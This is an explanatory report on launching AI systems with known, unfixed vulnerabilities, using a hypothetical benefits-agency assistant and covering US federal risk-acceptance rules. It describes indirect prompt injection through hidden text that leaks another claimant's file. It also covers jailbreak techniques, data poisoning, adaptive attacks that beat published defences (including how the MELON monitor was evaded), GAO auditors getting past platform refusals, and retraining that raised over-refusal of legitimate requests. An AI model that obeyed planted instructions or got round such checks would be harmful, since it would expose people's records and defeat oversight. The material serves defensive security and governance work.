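# Deploying AI systems with known, unfixed vulnerabilities: when it can be justified and how to respond if they are exploited

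## What does it mean to launch an AI system with a known, unfixed vulnerability?

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner does not permit. Organisations test new systems partly to find such weaknesses and fix them before launch. With AI systems, especially those built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text), testers sometimes find an attack that works, but nobody can fix the weakness behind it by launch day, or at all. If the organisation releases the system anyway, it is launching it with a known, unfixed vulnerability.

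*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an organisation accepts the risk of its software by default, since any program may contain flaws that nobody has found yet. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, adds that many AI systems already in service contain vulnerabilities that the vendor knows about and does not or cannot fix. Once a test reveals a vulnerability, launching the system means deciding to accept a risk that the people in charge had previously carried without choosing it, and somebody can later ask who made that decision and on what grounds.

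### The benefits assistant

A hypothetical benefits agency has built an assistant on a large language model. Claimants upload payslips, medical letters and tenancy agreements. The assistant reads each document, opens and updates the case file, and writes a reply to the claimant. Caseworkers do all of this by hand until the assistant launches.

Two weeks before launch, the agency's testers upload a letter containing a line of white text on a white background, invisible to a person reading the page. The line is an instruction to open a different claimant's file and copy its contents into the reply, and the assistant follows it.

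The assistant had permission to open the file and used it on a stranger's behalf, so nobody had to break into the database. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. By that standard, the agency has more to worry about than the leak, because the assistant can write to files as well as read them. The testers have not shown that hidden text can make it change another claimant's file.

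It is also ordinary to discover vulnerabilities shortly before launch. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American and allied security agencies, recommends that outside experts test AI systems that are ready to deploy. This is sensible advice, since only a finished system has all its connections in place, but it means that testers will find some vulnerabilities after the launch date has been set.

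### Words for attacks

The benefits assistant can have a vulnerability even if every line of its code is correct. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability on its *Vulnerability* page as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Its list of causes includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Here the agency connected a model that follows instructions in the text it reads to a tool that opens files, and neither would have leaked anything on its own.

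Exploiting a vulnerability means using it in an actual attack. A man who uploads a doctored letter after launch to learn his former partner's new address has exploited the flaw, whereas the testers only demonstrated it. CERT/CC also uses "exploit" as a noun for software that takes advantage of a vulnerability, though for a language model a single English sentence can be enough.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it on the owner's behalf, as the testers did with their white text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses a wider definition that covers any structured search for flaws, including undesirable behaviour that nobody foresaw. A red team's report may therefore mix attacks with the system's ordinary mistakes, and the agency has to separate them.

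Three kinds of attack come up most often.

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a language model reads, and that the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. In David C's example, which is close to the benefits case, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve that candidate for interview. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the system's main user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, in which the model reads the text in a document or web page while it works. The hidden line in the upload is indirect injection. Prompt injection is hard to fix because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data.

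A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a claimant might ask the assistant to play a forger in a story to get advice on faking a payslip. Users can also write the request in a code such as base64, or in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. The same typed message can be both a jailbreak and an injection, but for an agency the usual difference is that an injection can expose somebody's file, as the hidden line in the letter does, while a jailbreak like the forger's story only produces text.

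Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker controls part of the data the model learns from. If the agency later trained its assistant on past claims, a fraud ring could file hundreds of claims containing an unusual phrase, hoping the assistant would learn to treat any document with that phrase as verified. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version that needs no contact with the victim. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change their content.

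### Attack or ordinary error?

An ordinary error happens without an attacker, as when the assistant reads a smudged 3 on a payslip as an 8 and records the wrong income. Vassilev and colleagues place such errors outside the study of attacks on machine learning. The distinction matters once a system is live. Smudged payslips arrive at a fairly steady rate, so the agency can estimate how often the assistant misreads them by running it on a sample of old claims. But an attacker looks for a document that the assistant gets wrong, sends it again, and may tell others. A low error rate on typical documents is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is safe against hostile ones.

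Official definitions separate vulnerabilities from other flaws less firmly. NIST's online glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from federal publications. Several include weaknesses that an event may trigger by accident, and one covers any software mistake that causes unintended behaviour, without mentioning attackers or security.

The benefits assistant illustrates a possible reason for making those definitions broader. Suppose a woman uploads a letter in which a social worker has innocently written, "please also see her brother's file". The assistant opens the brother's file and quotes from it in the reply. The weakness and the harm are the same ones the testers found, but nobody attacked the system.

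An error can also become a vulnerability. Suppose the assistant always skips the overtime line on one employer's payslips. This is only an error until a claimant notices it and exploits it by choosing those payslips to hide income. A workable test is whether anyone could gain by choosing the input. If so, the agency should treat a known error as a vulnerability, even if every instance so far has been innocent.

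The distinction matters little to the person whose record leaks, and US law reflects this to some degree. The statutory definition of an incident covers harm or danger to information "without lawful authority", or a violation of law or policy, so an accidental disclosure can qualify. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for agencies, adopts this definition.

### Removing a flaw, reducing it and living with it

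Remediation is a change that removes the vulnerability. If a website lets anyone read any case file by changing a number in the address bar, a programmer can fix the flaw by adding the missing permission check. Mitigation is a change that makes exploitation less likely or less harmful while the vulnerability remains. The benefits agency could strip hidden text from every upload before the assistant reads it. That would stop the testers' letter, but an attacker could still try the same words in visible small print.

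American official documents disagree on whether "mitigating" a vulnerability can include remediating it. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) tells cloud providers that even a fully mitigated vulnerability still exists until someone remediates it. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* page uses a similar distinction, taken from the Department of Defense. Souppaya and Scarfone, however, count installing a patch as one way to "mitigate". An agency memo reporting that "the vulnerability has been mitigated" could therefore describe a flaw that is gone or one that is still there, so readers should check which the writer means.

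CERT/CC treats mitigation as at best a temporary solution until the full fix arrives, an approach that comes from settings where fixes usually do arrive. Lohn and Hoffman argue that mitigation has to come first for machine learning, since a patch may not be coming soon. Similarly, under FedRAMP's rules, a provider that can neither remediate nor fully mitigate a vulnerability should mitigate it partially and keep going.

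A compensating control is a protection outside the flawed component that limits what an attacker gains. In the benefits case, the database could block access to every file except that of the claimant whose upload the assistant is handling, whatever the assistant requests. NIST defines *compensating security control* more narrowly, as a substitute that gives protection equivalent or comparable to that of a control the federal baseline recommends. An agency that uses the phrase in a federal security document is claiming that level of protection, which a filter that catches only some hidden text would not provide.

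Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations are in place. Even if the agency strips out hidden text and limits database access to one file at a time, a claimant might still plant visible text that makes the assistant alter the claimant's own file, for example by lowering the recorded income. One definition in NIST's *residual risk* entry counts only the risk left after the organisation has documented and *performed* its responses. Under that definition, a protection scheduled for the spring does not reduce the residual risk of a January launch.

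Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named official to operate a system despite its residual risk. In the example, an official would sign a statement that the assistant may go live although claimants may be able to tamper with their own files. In the US federal government, this happens within a formal authorization process. Looser uses of "accept" can hide the fact that nobody made a decision. Souppaya and Scarfone's default acceptance covers flaws nobody knows of. FedRAMP's "accepted vulnerability" includes one that a provider has left unrepaired past the maximum overdue period, so a flaw can become "accepted" just because time has passed. NIST's glossary is closer to what a launch requires, since it defines responding to a risk as an "intentional and informed decision". NSA and its partners likewise tell organisations to document the threats, the possible impacts and the acceptance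 of the risk.

### The five options

With two weeks left, the benefits agency can do one of five things.

1. Delay the launch until a fix is ready. This is the natural choice when the fix has a date. If the weakness lies in how language models work, the delay has no obvious end, and the agency should say what it is waiting for.
2. Redesign the system so that the attack leads nowhere. The agency might split the assistant in two, so that the part that reads uploads cannot open case files. The new design would need its own testing, and it may do less than the old one.
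3. Restrict its use. The assistant could go live in a single office, or only summarise documents for caseworkers, with no access to case files. CERT/CC notes that switching off the affected feature is sometimes all that mitigation takes.
4. Launch with protections. The assistant keeps its planned functions, the agency adds mitigations and compensating controls, and an official accepts the residual risk.
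5. Abandon it. David C allows for this plainly: if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains, it may not be a good use of a language model.

An agency might try these options in turn, restricting the assistant in January, redesigning it by summer and dropping it if the redesign fails its tests.

Souppaya and Scarfone use a more general list of four responses to risk: accept, mitigate, transfer and avoid. Most of the agency's five options fit this list. Abandoning the assistant, for instance, avoids the risk, and launching with protections mitigates some of it and accepts the rest. The list also allows for accepting the vulnerable software as it is, which is not among the agency's options. Souppaya and Scarfone have in mind cases where existing controls already prevent exploitation or the likely impact is low, and neither is true of a demonstrated leak of claimants' records.

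The organisation also cannot transfer the risk, as it could in ordinary computing by buying insurance or renting software from a vendor who handles the patching. Insurance may pay for notification letters and lawyers after a leak, but it does not make a leaked address secret again. Renting helps only if the vendor can patch, and Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility to shift from vendors who cannot secure their models to the organisations that use them.

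### How an agency's position differs from a company's

A company with the same assistant and the same test result would have the same five options, but it would weigh them differently because its customers can usually leave. Someone who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks. A person who needs housing support has only one agency to apply to, and that agency may require the documents that the assistant will read. Lohn and Hoffman observe that smartphone owners can decide for themselves whether to switch off face recognition and which sensitive data to keep off their phones. Claimants can't make such choices, so the agency accepts the risk to their records on their behalf.

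The British health service is an older example of the same split. Lohn and Hoffman say it was particularly exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017 because it relied on old Windows XP machines, which had a known vulnerability and no available patch. Whatever the financial or technical reasons for keeping them, patients had no part in the choice, and most had no other health service to turn to.

An agency that refuses or cuts a benefit also generally has to explain why, and the claimant can challenge the explanation. That makes tampering with a file as serious as leaking one. If planted text changes a recorded income, the agency may refuse a benefit for a false official reason, and neither the caseworker nor the claimant may know where the figure came from. By contrast, a retailer whose assistant gets an order wrong can refund it without having to justify anything.

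Stopping also does a different kind of harm at a benefits agency than at a company. A company that withdraws a product loses sales and its customers buy elsewhere, but when a benefits agency stops processing claims, people wait for rent money. This favours launching only to the extent that the assistant would shorten the wait, which the agency has to show. The harm from stopping also changes over time. Two weeks before launch, caseworkers are still processing claims, so holding the assistant back leaves claimants no worse off than they are today. A year later, if the agency has moved those caseworkers to other duties, switching the assistant off could leave nobody to process claims.

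The contrast has exceptions. A water company's customers cannot leave either, and a private hospital holds records as sensitive as any agency's. But the benefits case combines all of these conditions: claimants cannot go elsewhere, the agency must be able to defend each decision, and an interruption affects people who may have no savings to cover it.

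## Why can some vulnerabilities in AI systems not be fixed before launch?

Whether the benefits agency should delay its launch depends on what it would be waiting for. Some vulnerabilities need more time to fix, some can be fixed only by the vendor, and some have no known fix.

### What each kind means for waiting

Suppose the testers also find that the assistant never logs claimants out, so the next person at a library computer can read the last person's claim. Programmers have known how to fix this for decades, but the team needs three weeks to write and test the change, and the launch is in two. Delaying the launch by one week would give them time to remove the flaw.

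The agency also rents its model from a vendor, whose document reader extracts all text, including white text on a white page. The agency cannot change that software, but it can report the problem and ask for a date for a fix. If the vendor gives one, the agency can plan around it much as it would around an estimate from its own programmers, though it has less control over whether the date holds. If the vendor declines, delaying the launch will not get the problem fixed.

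The assistant may follow instructions it finds in a letter, and this flaw has no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same is true of many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems, whereas a small code change can often fix an ordinary software flaw. One example is adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. An agency that waits for someone to fix such a flaw cannot say when it will launch.

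A single test can reveal more than one kind of vulnerability. The testers' letter exposed a flaw in how the document reader handles invisible text, which the vendor could fix. It also exposed the model's tendency to follow what it reads, which nobody knows how to fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording a class of attack separately from each instance of it, as security engineers do for ordinary software. The agency could then close its entry for hidden text and leave the one for prompt injection open.

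Ordinary computing has unfixable flaws too. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure system that networks use to route internet traffic between them. Engineers patch specific attacks where they can, make others harder to carry out and add defences around the weak part. So the lack of a fix does not by itself rule out using a system. But an agency that has not yet launched its assistant does not depend on it in the way the internet already depends on the Border Gateway Protocol.

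### What vendors agree to handle

When only the vendor can fix a flaw, a fix depends largely on whether the vendor considers it a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. These published policies explain how outsiders can report a weakness and which weaknesses count. Among the vendors, 36% had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

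Vendors that discussed specific AI flaws accepted reports of some much more often than others. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, compared with ten of fourteen (71%) for prompt injection and three of eleven (27%) for jailbreaks. These numbers are small because most of the 264 vendors had not taken a position.

Vendors' reasons for excluding a flaw can help an agency decide whether to wait for a fix. Some vendors said that the behaviour was expected or that the report showed no measurable harm. Others said that testers could not reproduce the result consistently, a common difficulty with models that answer the same question differently on different days. Google noted in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating it "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI also excluded some issues because it could not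 fix them directly. A vendor may therefore turn down a report because the flaw has no fix, in which case the agency gains nothing by waiting for that vendor.

The benefits agency has a better case than most because its testers showed that one claimant's letter could extract another claimant's file. It can report unauthorised access to data, with a working demonstration, instead of reporting that the model "can be injected". But a vendor that accepts a report does not commit to fixing the problem by a particular date. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timeline for responding, and a response may be only an acknowledgement. The policies were also changing quickly. At least twenty vendors revised their AI terms in 2024, and the study's data stop in August 2025. An agency that has a contract with the vendor can ask for more than these policies offer to outsiders.

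### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers learned to fix. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose a search page asks for a surname, pastes whatever the visitor types into a command and sends that command to the database. A visitor who types a piece of a command instead of a surname can make the database run it.

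The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database engine then treats the surname as data, even if it looks like a command. This works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it does not depend on recognising them.

The benefits assistant works differently:

1. The agency's developers write standing instructions, such as "read the document, update the file and draft a reply".
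2. The software adds the text of the claimant's letter to those instructions.
3. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
4. The model predicts the most likely next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Some of the tokens it produces are requests to use a tool, such as the one that opens case files.

This process has no equivalent of the gap in the database command. The developers' sentences and the claimant's both influence the prediction, and a sentence in the letter worded like an instruction can influence it as an instruction would. The developers can label the letter as data, but the labels are also tokens, so they reduce but don't eliminate the chance that the model will obey instructions in the letter.

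David C argues that the main lines of research on prompt injection all add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction internally. Some researchers try to detect injections, some train models to prioritize real instructions, and some mark the data more clearly. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

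This argument is based on how the models work, and he does not present it as a proof of impossibility. It explains why nobody can currently guarantee that a hostile letter will fail, but testing is needed to find out how often such letters succeed.

### How published defences held up

Researchers have published many defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve of these defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

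Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the defence responds and tries again. Earlier evaluations had mostly replayed fixed lists of known attacks, or used general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. In each round of an adaptive attack, the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the best and rewrites them. The attackers included language models that improved with practice, search programs, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

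| Approach | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions or labels in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96%; StruQ: every case tested |
| A separate filter that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

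The same researchers had measured success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% against theirs. The rates are not comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could.

Attackers can adapt to a specific defence, as they did with MELON, which detects instructions hidden in the material a model reads. MELON runs the model twice, once on the real task and once on a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model tries to use the same tool both times, the instruction to use it must have come from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. An attack program got around this by finding texts that told the model not to use the tool when it was only summarising, so the alarm did not go off.

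The filters failed because many of the successful attack texts did not look hostile, and some read like routine notes about company procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail, which would be a problem for any benefits office.

The tests were demanding because the attackers had large computing budgets and the program that attacked the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a claimant uploading letters could not. Nasr and colleagues say they were not measuring how hard each defence is to break. But the people in the competition had limited information about the systems they attacked, and together they succeeded in every scenario. An agency should therefore give little weight to a vendor's claim that a product blocks 99% of known attacks, unless someone has also tried to break that specific product.

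### What retraining leaves behind

Retraining is the closest thing a language model has to a patch. The vendor collects attacks that worked, pairs them with the right response and trains the model on them. But the model has to learn from these examples without being given the rule behind them. If most of them contain phrases like "ignore your instructions", the model may learn to reject that phrase and similar ones but still follow a letter that presents the same demand as office procedure.

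Most of the successful attacks on models trained this way imitated messages from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare this result with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect models against new ones. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training did help there, but only against the kinds of attack used.

Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody wanted to change. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate requests more often. In a benefits office, a model retrained not to follow instructions in documents might ignore a doctor's letter asking the agency to write to the patient's daughter.

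The same trade-off affects the separate classifiers that screen a model's conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests, says Fable's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses because the company chose a wider safety margin.

Making a model safer does not always make it refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the agency cannot know in advance whether a particular fix will increase those refusals. Retraining may also change how the model reads smudged payslips, so if the vendor delivers a fix three days before launch, the agency has to test the system again.

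### Current success rates

Results on prompt injection tests were much better in 2026 than a year earlier. One of the most useful tests comes from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks in public contests. On 1,810 of its indirect prompt injections, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have used the same attacks, so these figures don't show whose model is safer.

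Repeated attempts make a successful attack much more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for a single strong attack on that model in late 2025. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist repeated attempts. So the agency can't calculate a persistent claimant's chance of success from the single-attempt rate. It needs a test that allows as many attempts as the claimant would have.

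How well a model resists attacks also depends on where it is used. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment in February 2026, but when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
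| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% (57.1% at 200 with added safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with added safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan indirect injection | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan indirect injection | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

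In the table, a rate for one attempt is the share of attempts that succeed, and a rate for several attempts is the chance that at least one succeeds.

OpenAI's own automated tests found lower attack success rates. Indirect attacks succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks succeeded less often, in about 0.05% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The benefits assistant faces mainly indirect attacks because it reads documents from strangers all day. TechRepublic also cautions that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability depends on how many people attack and on what the model can reach when an attack works.

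OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their own models for jailbreaks. OpenAI used attackers that adjust their approach over several turns of conversation, and counted a model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in these tests, which OpenAI ran without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in normal use. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreaks in Fable 5.1.

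### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tried to get four of the most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to help plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours.

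Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO designed its test. The auditors consulted experts and chose two scenarios, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm. They picked the platforms from usage statistics and randomly assigned each to a scenario. They labelled the results with letters, which GAO's public summary does not match to the products.

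In every case the platforms' safeguards refused, removed information or suspended an account, and the auditors got round them with common techniques. The auditors then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO notes that the information was not new. However, the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

The four tests show that a determined person could get past all the protections on each product within a day, using existing methods. An agency that builds on one of these models should assume that some of its users can do the same. Four tests are too few to establish a success rate, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests also predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

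### Are these flaws permanent?

The best evidence that seemingly unfixable vulnerabilities can be fixed comes from browser agents, models that read web pages and act on them. The Decoder reports that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. Seven months earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

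The rate was zero only with two added layers of protection, one that scans incoming material before the model processes it and one that blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Without them it was 3.7%, worse than the older Sonnet 5's 0.93%. The model still follows some hostile instructions and the software around it catches them, so the layers mitigate the vulnerability without removing it. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible scenarios, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but attackers do not choose their scenarios at random.

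Tests also become less useful as they age. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that single attacks from an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that the rate stayed close to zero even after 100 attempts. On the newer Gray Swan test, attacks on the later Claude Mythos 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time, probably because the newer attacks are better and not because the model is weaker. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

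Some of the progress seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps looking for new weaknesses, which resembles the method that worked in image recognition. Astra also improved against jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training and that differed considerably from the ones it had used, and this improvement is harder to explain as memorised answers.

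A falling success rate is compatible with David C's claim that nobody can rule the attack out, but it is a reason not to treat the risk as constant. On The Decoder's figures, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half between Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July. An agency has no date by which it can expect prompt injection to be solved, but it could wait for the success rate on its own test to fall to a particular level, which may happen within a model release or two. It would have to write down that level before it starts waiting and test each new model on the agency's own letters, because no vendor's benchmark contains its case files.

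## Who in government may accept the risk, and under what rules?

The benefits agency's project team can recommend launching in January or waiting for a safer model, but it cannot accept the risk. In a US federal agency, a senior official must authorize every information system, including one that uses AI, before it runs. If the AI could significantly affect people's rights, safety or benefits, an official must also sign to accept the risk of using it.

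### The authorization to operate

An authorization to operate is a formal decision by a senior official, called the authorizing official, that a system may run. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires this authorization in Circular A-130, its general policy on federal information systems.

CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, has published its own procedure, which follows a framework from NIST. At the benefits agency, the same steps would go roughly like this:

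1. Assessors test the system's protections and write an assessment report on which ones work, which do not and what to change. The white-text letter goes into this report.
2. The system's owner writes a plan of action and milestones, which officials usually shorten to POA&M. It lists each open weakness with a corrective action, the person responsible and a target date.
3. The owner sends both documents to the authorizing official, along with a security plan, a risk assessment, a privacy impact assessment and a contingency plan that staff have rehearsed.
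4. The authorizing official considers how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, and compares the result with the agency's tolerance for risk. The official then decides whether to accept, mitigate, transfer or avoid the risk.
5. The official signs an authorization or a denial, and the agency records the decision with the significant weaknesses that remain.

At CMS, the authorizing official is the chief information officer, who cannot delegate the decision. The system's owner, a privacy expert and several security staff review the package first. Even after accepting a risk, the chief information officer can require staff to mitigate a weakness before the system goes live.

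A CMS authorization usually lasts three years, but a system needs a new one after a major change. CMS counts a software upgrade as major if it is likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy. A breach also counts as a major change. Vendors often replace their language models, so an agency that rents one should expect to reopen the authorization decision well before the three years are up.

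Some officials can also authorize a system with conditions. In its guide to AI cybersecurity, the Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) requires conditional authorization for systems that skipped a step in the process or lack the evidence for full approval. For the benefits assistant, the conditions might be that it runs in one office, cannot write to case files and needs a new decision after six months.

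### Recording a flaw that has no fix

A plan of action suits a weakness that somebody knows how to remove. For the login problem on library computers, the agency can list the missing logout, the programmer responsible for adding it, and a completion date three weeks away. The entry for prompt injection has to stay open because the agency cannot give a completion date for fixing it. The agency can still set dates for mitigations, such as restricting database access to one claimant's file before launch, and for repeating the attack tests.

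The rules that FedRAMP is now replacing had categories for vulnerabilities that remain unfixed. One of these, the "operational requirement" in FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, covered findings that the provider could not remediate, often because a fix would stop the system from working as intended or because a vendor had said it would not offer one. The provider needed approval to use this label, and had to keep listing the finding as an open risk and reassess it periodically. FedRAMP would not approve the label for a high-risk vulnerability, though a provider could mitigate the flaw to lower the risk.

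A "vendor dependency" is a flaw that awaits a vendor's fix. The provider had to ask the vendor about progress at least once a month, and had 30 days to reduce a high risk to moderate with compensating controls. The benefits agency could use both categories in its own plan, listing the document reader's handling of white text as a vendor dependency and the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads as an operational requirement.

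### Shorter patching deadlines

In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, shortened the time agencies have to fix known software flaws. Civilian executive agencies must follow CISA's binding operational directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026). The deadline for each flaw depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether CISA lists the flaw as already exploited, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give partial or total control of the system.

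Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports deadlines of 3 to 60 days, although the least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. The three-day deadline applies to a listed flaw in an exposed system that an attacker could take over completely by automated means. For such a flaw, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by December 7, 2026.

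CISA had typically allowed about three weeks to fix flaws on its list, and more recently about two, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. In announcing the change, CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Kecia Hoyt of the security firm Flashpoint had told Reuters that three days would be impossible for some organisations because they have to test patches before installing them.

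The directive does little to settle what to do about prompt injection. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's guidance does not cover vulnerabilities without a patch. CISA's list also relies on CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known flaws, and these are mostly assigned to flaws in widely used products. The weakness in the benefits assistant comes from how one agency connected a model to its case files, so it probably has no CVE identifier. The agency has a deadline for patching any listed bug in the assistant's server, but only the authorizing official's judgement to guide its response to the hidden instructions.

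### New rules for cloud services

The benefits agency also depends on how its model's vendor handles vulnerabilities. FedRAMP had planned to require cloud providers to follow its new vulnerability rules starting in June 2027. After CISA issued its directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date to December 7, 2026. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

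| | Older FedRAMP rules | Rules from December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How providers rank a flaw | Critical, high, moderate or low | By its likely effect on agencies, from N1 to N5, and by whether attackers could exploit it and reach it from the internet |
| Time limit | 30 days for critical and high, 90 for moderate, 180 for low | From 12 hours to 192 days, depending on the ranking and the type of certification |
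| What providers must achieve | Remediation, with some exceptions | Remediation, or mitigation that lowers the N-rating |
| If no fix is possible | An exception that needs approval | Partial mitigation, and an "accepted vulnerability" label by 192 days |

The new time limits are recommendations. Suppose a vendor with a Class C certification, the second strictest of four, has a flaw rated N4, meaning an attack could cripple one agency's use of the service or disrupt several agencies. If attackers could probably exploit the flaw and reach it from the internet, the vendor should reduce the potential harm enough to lower the rating within four days. FedRAMP also advises providers not to put new equipment or software into service with a vulnerability on CISA's list, which is the closest the new rules come to banning a launch with a known flaw.

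A flaw can be reachable from the internet even if the vulnerable part has no internet connection. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) gives the example of SQL injection, in which a hostile command travels through a public website to a database on a private network. A hostile instruction in a claimant's letter could reach the benefits assistant in the same way. FedRAMP lets a provider stop treating a flaw as reachable once the provider intercepts or cleans hostile input before the vulnerable part processes it. Doing so for prompt injection would be hard to justify, given how often Nasr and colleagues got hostile text past filters.

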